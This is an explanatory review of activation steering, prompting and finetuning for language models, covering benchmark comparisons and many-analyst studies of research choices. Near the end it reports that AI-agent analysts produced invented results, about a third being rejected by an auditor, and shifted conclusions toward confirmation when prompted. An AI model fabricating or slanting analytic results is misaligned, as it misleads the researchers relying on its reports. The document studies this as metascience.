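# How Far Conclusions about Steering versus Prompting Depend on Analysts' Choices

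## What are steering, prompting and finetuning, and how are they compared?

A language model is a program that continues text. People who use one usually want a particular kind of continuation, such as a summary in plain English or a polite customer-service reply. They have three broad ways to get it. Prompting gives the model written instructions. Finetuning trains the model further, which changes its stored parameters (its weights). Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes between input and output (its activations), without changing the input text or the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as forms of adaptation and sorts them by whether they modify inputs, weights or activations.

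Published comparisons disagree about whether steering, prompting or finetuning works best. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences between models and methods, but some may come from researchers' decisions, such as which topics to test or who grades the answers. Separating these two sources is a problem for metascience, the study of how research is done. Seeing where the decisions enter takes a little knowledge of how the methods work and are compared.

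### Activations and the steering equation

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The model uses the last layer's vectors to predict the next token. The vectors from the earlier layers are called activations. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 entries.

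Each layer takes the vector that reaches it and adds its own result, so a running total, called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this idea.

Most steering adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

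h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, which papers also call the coefficient or factor. As a small example, suppose activations have three entries, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 5. Then αv = (3, 0, 4) and h' = (5, −1, 4.5). Since v has length 1, the activation has moved 5 units in the direction of v. The original activation was only about 2.3 units long, so this change could easily obscure whatever else it encoded. With α = 0.5 the result is (2.3, −1, 0.9), a much smaller change. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction, which researchers use to suppress a concept.

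A common variant, clamping, sets how strongly a concept is active instead of adding a fixed amount. It therefore changes the model's activations a lot where the concept was absent and only a little where it was already present. Jørgensen and Hansen use clamping, while most of the other work described here adds a fixed amount. The symbol α can therefore mean the level set or the amount added, depending on the method.

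### Where the vector comes from

Steering relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers find that direction in several ways.

The simplest method is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (1.1, 0.2, 0.9) with the concept and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) without it, the difference is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the v in the example above.

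Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies it to activations from texts that express the concept. The direction it finds does not necessarily represent the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a vector that can serve as v. The training uses no labels, so someone has to determine which feature, if any, represents the concept.

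Researchers can also train v directly. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept in text and to make answers containing it more probable when the vector is added. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents RePS, which learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains v so that the model favours the answer with the concept when v is added, and the answer without it when any positive component along v is removed from the activation.

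### Prompting and finetuning

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, such as "mention baseball in every answer". A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. The three-shot prompts in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) include three pairs of answers drawn at random from the training data. In each pair, one answer fits the concept and the other does not.

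Researchers use these terms more loosely in practice than this suggests. Wu, Arora and colleagues have a second language model write the steering prompt and allow the prompt to include examples. They state that the result is not a zero-shot baseline. Xu and colleagues, however, cite that work as the source of what they call their 0-shot prompt.

Full finetuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computation and produces a complete new copy of the model for each purpose. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4, where B has four columns and A has four rows, adjusts 32,768.

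LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, also freezes the weights, but it learns an edit to the activations:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R defines a small number of directions. Training sets W and b, which compute the values that the activation should take along those directions, and the formula replaces the existing values with these. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the edit depends on h. LoReFT also edits activations only at the tokens of the prompt, not at the tokens of the answer.

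LoReFT is hard to classify because it is trained like a finetuning method but acts on activations like a steering method. Wu, Arora and colleagues count it as finetuning. Ostermann and colleagues list the ReFT family under steering, and Wu, Yu and colleagues include both LoReFT and LoRA among their "intervention-based methods for steering". A claim such as "finetuning beats steering" can therefore depend on how analysts classify this one method.

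### How a comparison works

The comparison matters to anyone choosing a method of control, because the computing resources each method needs will often not settle the choice. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) estimates that a 100-token steering prompt adds roughly 2.5 per cent to the memory that a 7-billion-parameter model needs for a 4,096-token context, against about 0.02 per cent for a steering vector. Both are small, so the choice often depends on performance and on robustness to users who try to talk the model out of its instructions. The comparison also matters to people who assess interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's activations represent. If a researcher claims that some direction represents honesty, pushing the model's activations along it is a causal test of the claim. A poor result may mean that the direction is wrong, or that the researcher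 picked a bad layer or steering strength. A funder considering whether to drop sparse autoencoders because of one table of results should want to know which explanation is right.

A typical comparison has six steps, and researchers can reasonably make different choices at each one. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, is a convenient guide to these steps because several later comparisons borrow its procedure.

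1. Choose the concepts. AxBench samples 500 for each model and layer from short descriptions that language models had written for SAE features; one example is "References to rental services and associated equipment". Xu and colleagues had a language model draft 72 concepts in three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), at three levels of detail that run from a general attitude down to a specific word the answer must contain. Jørgensen and Hansen took theirs from the tags that users attach to posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, such as "baseball".

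2. Build the vector, the prompt or the training set. AxBench uses 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the half with the concept, and the finetuned models learn from that half alone. Someone must also pick the layer. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, Wu, Arora and colleagues used layers 20 and 31; Jørgensen and Hansen used 17 and 32. Then there is the question of how hard to tune each method. AxBench tuned training settings on ten concepts, and for vectors that can detect concepts as well as steer, it kept the settings that detected best, which need not be the ones that steer best.

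3. Choose the steering strength. For each concept, AxBench generates answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, picks the best strength on five of the instructions and reports the score on the other five. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths on 20 instructions and repeat the split many times to reduce noise. Xu and colleagues search on a separate validation set. A prompt has no α, though nothing prevents a researcher from writing 14 prompts and keeping the best one in the same way.

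4. Generate the answers. AxBench draws its instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a general collection of user requests with no connection to the concepts, and stops each answer at 128 tokens. Xu and colleagues use questions written for each concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 768 tokens for their larger models. Sampling settings vary too. Many steering papers penalise the model for repeating itself, and Wu, Arora and colleagues decline to do so on the ground that ordinary users do not.

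5. Have a judge score the answers. The judge can be a language model, a script or a person. In AxBench it is GPT-4o-mini, which rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present (the concept score), whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini and a scale from 0 to 4. For rules that code can check, Wu, Yu and colleagues replace the model with a script for the concept rating. *Steering at the Source* (2026) measures different things: a judge rates the target trait and the coherence of the text, and separate tests cover general knowledge, instruction-following and how predictable the text looks to the unsteered model.

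6. Aggregate. The researcher combines the ratings for each answer, or keeps them apart, and then averages over answers and concepts. AxBench reports an average composite score and also a win rate, the share of concepts on which a method beats the SAE, with ties counting half.

Researchers know that these choices matter. Xu and colleagues, for example, list the layer, how the data are paired, the steering strength and the judge among their study's limitations. Even if each of the six steps had only two defensible options, the same comparison could be run in 64 (2⁶) ways. Each complete set of choices is called a specification, and a paper usually reports only a few specifications.

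### The composite score

AxBench and several of its successors combine the three ratings with a harmonic mean. Writing c for the concept rating, i for instruction-following and f for fluency, the composite score is

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it counts as 0 if any rating is 0. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lowest rating than an ordinary average does, so a method cannot make up for a missing concept with good prose.

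Wu, Arora and colleagues include some rated answers that illustrate the formula. The instruction asks for an explanation of natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model's answer compares evolution to a sculptor and gets c = 1, i = 2, f = 2, so S = 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The answer from the model steered with an SAE feature states that natural selection "was a resounding success". It gets 1, 1 and 2, so S = 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A third answer, from a model steered weakly with ReFT-r1, explains the biology but leaves out the concept. Its ratings are 0, 2 and 1, so its composite score is 0, although their ordinary average is 1.

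The order of averaging also matters. Suppose a method is rated 2, 2 and 2 on one answer and 0, 2 and 2 on another. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the composite score for each answer and then average, which gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, for a composite score of 1.5.

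## What have the published comparisons found?

Much of the argument about steering and prompting goes back to the results that Wu, Arora and colleagues published with the AxBench benchmark in January 2025. Prompting beat every steering method they tried, usually by a wide margin. Since then, other researchers have reported steering methods that match or beat prompting on AxBench, and some have found that the better approach depends on the task.

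### AxBench

AxBench compares twelve methods at four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (the 2B model), and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version (the 9B model). Both models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. Each site has its own 500 concepts, taken from SAE feature labels. The table gives the average composite scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for the seven strongest methods.

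| Site | Prompting | LoReFT | Full finetuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
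| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues had the resources to run full finetuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model. The full finetuning average of 0.676 covers two sites, so it is not comparable with the other averages.

The averages also combine different results for the two models. Prompting and LoReFT both score about 0.71 on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting scores about 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Prompting's average lead over LoReFT, the best finetuning method, therefore comes entirely from the larger model, perhaps because larger models follow written instructions better. Scores also depend on the layer. Moving from layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9B model lowers ReFT-r1's score from 0.630 to 0.401 and cuts the score for difference in means by about half.

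The win rates show that the SAE's average of 0.151 on the 2B model at layer 20 combines scores of 0 on most concepts with an average of about 0.4 on the rest. One of the weaker methods, a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more probable, averages 0.001 in the same setting. Any answer with a composite score above 0 scores at least 1, and each concept's score is an average over five answers, so this method must have scored 0 on all but two or three of the 500 concepts. Yet its win rate against the SAE is 32 per cent. A tie counts as half a win, so nearly all of that must come from ties at 0, which means the SAE must also have scored 0 on roughly 64 per cent of the concepts.

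Bad labels could produce that pattern. If a feature labelled "rental services" really responds to something narrower, no steering strength will help. Wu, Arora and colleagues accept that the poor SAE scores partly reflect the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They also tried replacing each concept's feature with the one that best detected the concept in their training texts. In detection, the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, averaged over sites, rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering scores did not improve (0.157, against 0.165 before), so a feature that detects a concept well need not be good at producing it.

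### Later methods on the same benchmark

In June 2025, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with one computed for each request (*HYPERSTEER*). They trained a second network, a modified copy of the model they wanted to steer, on up to 16,000 AxBench concepts. This network takes a description of a concept and outputs a steering vector. In the best version, it also takes the model's activations on the user's instruction.

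On concepts from its training set, with new instructions, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B, compared with prompting scores of 0.731 and 1.075 that Sun and colleagues took from AxBench. On 500 concepts outside the training set, HyperSteer fell to 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The second comparison seems more informative for anyone who wants to control a model on a new topic, since a prompt needs no training on the concept. Still, 0.608 is higher than the 0.509 that ReFT-r1 achieved with training on each concept it steered. Much of the gain comes from access to the user's instruction, without which HyperSteer scored only 0.373 and 0.633 on unseen concepts.

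Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations and tried to copy it. They ran models on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could go either way, and close to zero at many others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the amount vary:

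h' = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets v, w and b. Suppose α = 2. If w · h + b is −0.4 at one token, λ is 0 and the activation does not change. If w · h + b is 2.5 at the next token, the activation moves by 5v. The most successful version acts at every layer and is trained to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces.

This version scored 0.871 on the 2B model at layer 20, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that PSR can beat the prompting it imitates because one can train it only on cases where the prompt worked. The user can also raise α beyond the strength of the prompt.

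PSR scored higher than prompting on the concept but lower on relevance to the instruction. On the 2B model, the average concept rating rose from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064 with PSR, while the relevance rating fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the 9B model, the concept rating rose from 1.055 to 1.202 and the relevance rating fell from 1.858 to 1.743. The composite score still rose because a harmonic mean responds most to the lowest rating, and prompting's lowest rating was for the concept.

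The version of PSR also mattered. Heyman and Vandeputte tested eight versions, which combined fixed or variable strength, one layer or all layers, and two training objectives. Three beat prompting on the 2B model, but only one did on the 9B. When restricted to one layer on the 9B, PSR scored 0.900 if trained to match the prompt's activations and 0.667 if trained to make the desired answers more probable. On the 2B, the second objective did better, scoring 0.618 against 0.367.

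In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues independently reran 23 methods on AxBench's concepts, at layer 20 of the same two models, with new training data and GPT-4o-mini again as the judge. They confirmed that PSR beats prompting on the composite score. They also measured eleven side effects, including losses in relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. At its chosen strength, PSR worsened these measures by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more of this damage. This does not show that prompting is better overall, because PSR reached levels of concept expression that the prompt did not.

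HyperSteer did less well in the rerun. On 50 concepts with the 2B model, it raised the concept rating by 0.79 over the unsteered model, compared with 0.96 for the prompt. It also lost more relevance (0.34 versus 0.11) and more fluency (0.16 versus 0.01).

### Prompting and steering together

Users can combine steering and prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the combination on an adapted version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as a ban on commas. In one condition, they included the instruction in the prompt. In another, they left it out and steered the model with a vector for that type of instruction. In the third, they used both the written instruction and the vector.

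Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed on all four models tested. The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 on a 100-point scale. On Gemma-2-9B, the share rose from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent and coherence barely changed. The other combinations also nearly always beat prompting alone, although one all-layer version did slightly worse on Gemma-2-9B.

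With a fixed vector at one layer and no written instruction, Gemma-2-9B scored only 13.4 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for the untouched model. With both the vector and the instruction, it scored 91.5 per cent, almost six points more than with the instruction alone. Analysts who tested steering only by itself would have concluded that this vector was useless.

Steering without the prompt did worse, at least on the full set of instructions. All-layer PSR, trained to make the desired answers more probable, beat prompting on one of the four models. Some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "write sections" can't express. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the types of instruction that need such details, the same method beat prompting on three of the four models.

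### Results outside AxBench

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, noted that a prompt acts once, at the start, while most steering continues at every token. They asked whether steering could also act briefly and stop.

Part of their case is mathematical. An attention head is the component of a layer that lets one token draw on earlier ones. It gives each earlier token j a weight aⱼ and a value vⱼ, and outputs the weighted average:

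o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

A prompt token p adds aₚvₚ to the numerator and aₚ to the denominator of an attention head's weighted average. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by changing an existing token n so that its weight becomes aₙ + aₚ and its value becomes (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ). For example, if the existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and the prompt token has weight 1 and value 4, the steered token needs weight 3 and value 2. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists under certain conditions, for one head with the other activations held fixed. They do not prove that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole model as it generates text.

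Their experiments test the looser idea that an early push can be enough. In prefix steering, they add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. In one example, they steered only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Across four models and five tasks, short interventions often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less harm to accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions.

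How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompting did well at producing positive sentiment, politeness and boxed mathematical answers. Steering had more effect on refusals of harmful requests and on plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to do so reinforces that tendency, while an instruction to use plain text has to overcome it. This explanation is plausible, but a contrast between two formats is weak evidence for it.

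*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal. It compares prompting, LoRA finetuning and three steering methods on four models, each with and without instruction tuning. Prompting and finetuning were better than steering at adding any of 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, to answers to general requests, and they produced more fluent text. But all three steering methods did better than prompting and finetuning at keeping the models from producing toxic text in response to provocative prompts.

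Macocco and colleagues also found that steering barely added concepts to instruction-tuned models. That fits the poor AxBench scores of simpler methods such as difference in means, but it does not hold for all steering methods. ReFT-r1, HyperSteer and PSR all had substantial effects on instruction-tuned Gemma models. Macocco and colleagues used simple prompts, and they acknowledge that automatically optimised ones might be better at removing toxicity.

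Researchers have also revisited which concepts and tasks make a fair test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting wins on AxBench but loses to a new steering method on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Xu and colleagues object that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow, and Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

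### Three kinds of disagreement

The main comparisons differ in almost every column:

| Comparison | Models | Concepts or tasks | Rival prompt | Judge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Arora and colleagues (AxBench) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 500 SAE labels per site | Written by a language model | GPT-4o-mini | Prompting; level with LoReFT on the 2B |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | AxBench concepts, seen and unseen in training | AxBench's | GPT-4o-mini | Level on seen concepts; prompting on unseen ones |
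| Heyman and Vandeputte, AxBench | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 500 AxBench concepts per model | AxBench's | GPT-4o-mini | Steering (all-layer PSR) |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, IFEval | Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12 types of format instruction | The instruction itself | Script, with GPT-4.1-mini for coherence | The two combined |
| Macocco and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B | 60 concepts to add; toxicity to remove | Simple templates | OLMo2-32B | Prompting and finetuning for adding; steering for removing |
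| Zhu and Zhu | Two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models | Safety, sentiment, politeness, two answer formats | Written for each task | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Depends on the task |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 500 AxBench concepts | One written by a language model, one fixed template | GPT-4o-mini, plus standard tests | PSR on the composite score; no steering method once side effects count |

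Some of these results only appear to conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. Prompting may well be better at making a model talk about carrots while steering is better at keeping it from being abusive. PSR's success in 2026 does not contradict AxBench either, because PSR did not exist when Wu, Arora and colleagues ran their tests. Both findings can be right in each case, but neither justifies a general claim about steering.

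Chance can also produce a disagreement, and we can roughly gauge its effect from repeated measurements of prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte reran the AxBench prompt baseline and got 0.720 on the 2B model and 1.054 on the 9B, compared with the published 0.731 and 1.075. Those gaps of 0.011 and 0.021 are about as large as HyperSteer's lead over prompting on seen concepts (0.011 and 0.016), so that lead is best treated as a tie. PSR's lead on the 2B is far larger, at 0.140. Its lead on the 9B is 0.045 over the published prompting score and 0.066 over the rerun, which is probably more than noise, though it comes from the best of eight versions. Scores also vary with the list of concepts. Prompting on the 2B model ranges from 0.698 to 0.762 across three lists of 500 concepts, and the choice of layer cannot explain this because prompting doesn't involve one.

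In the remaining cases, researchers asked nearly the same question but analysed it differently. PSR on Gemma 2 is the clearest. Yang and colleagues agree with Heyman and Vandeputte that it beats prompting on the composite score, but they reach a different overall verdict because they also count damage to mathematics, safety and other abilities. Counting that damage arguably changes the question, and the border is blurred. The IFEval result is a purer example, since leaving out some types of instruction took the same method from one win in four to three in four. HyperSteer is harder to place. Yang and colleagues used new training data, and they chose one strength for each method, whereas AxBench chooses one for each concept. Either change might explain why HyperSteer fell behind prompting in their rerun, and neither paper contains the experiment that would separate them.

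## How much do analysts disagree when they study the same question?

The two evaluations of HyperSteer differed in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show how much any single decision mattered. A many-analyst study avoids this problem by giving the same data and question to independent teams, who analyse the data however they think best. Any disagreement must then come from the analysts' defensible choices or their mistakes. The best-known studies of this kind come from the social sciences, neuroscience and finance.

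### Human analysts

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, while 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

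The range exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. Fifteen of the 29 estimates fell between 1.21 and 1.39, and the two near 3 were very imprecise, one with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66. But even teams with the same estimate could reach different verdicts. Two teams estimated 1.28, but only one could report a significant difference, because its interval of 1.04 to 1.57 excluded 1, while the other team's ran from 0.77 to 2.13.

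The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or league, and their methods ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other teams' ratings of their work each explained little of the variation in results.

Verdicts also varied more than the underlying evidence in a brain imaging study. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task involving risky decisions. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams said yes. For each of three others, 6 per cent did, and for the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did.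 On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would give 50 per cent.

Before answering, each team made a map of how strongly each point in the brain responded. For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps but still gave different answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suspected that this was because the teams had used different cut-offs for significance and different boundaries for the brain regions. But when they applied one cut-off method and one set of boundaries to all the maps, the answers varied about as much as before. The pooled maps supported four of the hypotheses, although only one hypothesis had been endorsed by a majority of teams.

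Researchers in the field had expected many more teams to say yes. In a prediction market, researchers who had taken part in the analysis predicted that an average of 60 per cent of teams would do so, and other researchers predicted 69 per cent. The actual average was about 28 per cent.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and healthcare. The teams' results differed in direction. Of the 1,253 statistical models that produced usable results, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17 per cent showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of the 89, 54 rejected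 the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues recorded the decisions behind each model and tried to predict the results from 107 of them. The recorded decisions explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2 per cent. Overall, 95.2 per cent remained unexplained.

The decisions could still have been important despite that figure. Suppose adding a control variable raises the estimate by 0.02 with one measure of immigration and lowers it by 0.02 with the other. Its average effect is zero, so an analysis that looks at one decision at a time will find no effect, even though the variable changes every result. Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of decisions, but they had only 87 cases at team level and could not include many pairs at once. In a later analysis, Saltelli and colleagues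 concluded that most of the variation in this case came from interactions between decisions (cited in Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026, *Pinpointing Pivot Points*).

In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same financial market data. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from having a limited sample. Menkveld and colleagues use "nonstandard error" for the additional uncertainty that comes from differences between researchers. Nonstandard errors were sizeable, though smaller for work that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly. Rounds of peer review reduced them. Participants underestimated their size.

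The organisers of these projects may have picked unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by sampling 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and taking one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each claim, for a total of 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74 per cent reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, 24 per cent found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2 per cent found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34 per cent of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57 per cent within 0.20.

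In this broad sample, analysts rarely reversed the original conclusion but often failed to confirm it. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80. Reanalyses of experiments agreed with the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often than reanalyses of observational studies, which is relevant here because steering comparisons are experiments. However, the sample is biased because Aczel and colleagues had to leave out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published results they could not reproduce. The analysts also had access to the original papers, which may have influenced their choices.

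### Forking paths

These analysts could reach different answers without cheating. Breznau and colleagues promised co-authorship to every team that finished the project, whatever its results, which removed the usual reward for a striking finding.

*The garden of forking paths*, a 2013 manuscript by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, argues that results can depend on analysts' choices without any fishing (running many analyses and reporting the one that worked), even when the researcher had the hypothesis in advance. A researcher may run a single analysis but choose it after looking at the data. With different data, the same researcher would have made a different choice that seemed just as natural.

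Suppose that prompting and steering are equally good, and that a researcher could compare them on either concept expression or fluency. Each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant difference by luck. The researcher reads some of the answers, notices which measure seems to separate the methods, and tests only that one. If the two measures are independent and the researcher always picks the more promising one, the chance of a false finding is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, almost double the nominal rate, even though the researcher ran only one test.

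*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) applies this reasoning to machine learning, where researchers choose the performance metric, the dataset and many training settings. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they begin. But Bell and Kampman point out that a preregistered study still follows only one plan, so it can't show whether another reasonable plan would have led to a different result. Breznau and colleagues' results support this, since their teams submitted plans before running their models and still disagreed about the sign of the effect.

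### AI analysts

Many-analyst studies are slow and expensive when the analysts are human. They are much cheaper with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that would be hard to run on people.

Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of the finance study in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, using 150 AI agents, 100 built on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trends in the trading of one large American fund from 2015 to 2024. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Gao and Xiao estimated that the original study took about 27 person-years of human effort.

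The agents disagreed, often because of one choice. When asked whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, since a rising share price increases the dollar value of each trade. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between agents. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure the span was at most 0.25 points. For two of the six hypotheses, though, the most influential choice accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

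Agents' choices depended on the model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelations, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the spread on the volume question fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Agents can therefore agree because they tend to choose the same method. All 150 original agents estimated trends by ordinary linear regression, and none used an approach based on relative changes that 58 per cent of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao think the wording of their instructions may have contributed to this.

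They also tried to narrow the disagreement. Written reviews from other agents led 42 per cent of the agents to change their measure, but the spread stayed almost the same because the changes had no common direction. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a much bigger effect. Among agents whose choice of measure converged, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 per cent. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation, and the results on the volume question support that explanation. There, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents with good reasons for their original measure should not have switched so readily. The human teams in Menkveld and colleagues' study also saw top-rated papers at a late stage, so some of their convergence may have been imitation too.

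In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied what widens or shifts the spread. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets: the football data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and surveys of American voters. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each analysis and rejected about a third for problems such as invented results.

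The analyses that passed still disagreed, and on the voter surveys they differed about the direction of the effect. Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible modestly changed how often it supported the hypothesis, while telling it to look for supporting evidence had a large effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under instructions that openly encouraged a search for a positive result than under the most sceptical instructions.

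The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to seek confirmation, compared with just over a fifth of the others. But the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the analyses that passed. An audit can show that each analysis is acceptable without revealing that someone chose it from many acceptable ones because of its result.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

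The main objection to these studies is that the question was often vague, so the teams were answering different questions. Two sociologists who reanalysed the football data in 2021 made this case after finding at least four interpretations of the question about skin colour and red cards in the teams' reports. Some teams measured the plain difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most tried to measure discrimination, which requires comparing players who are alike in other ways, such as position. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards, and a few deliberately used unorthodox methods to add variety to the project.

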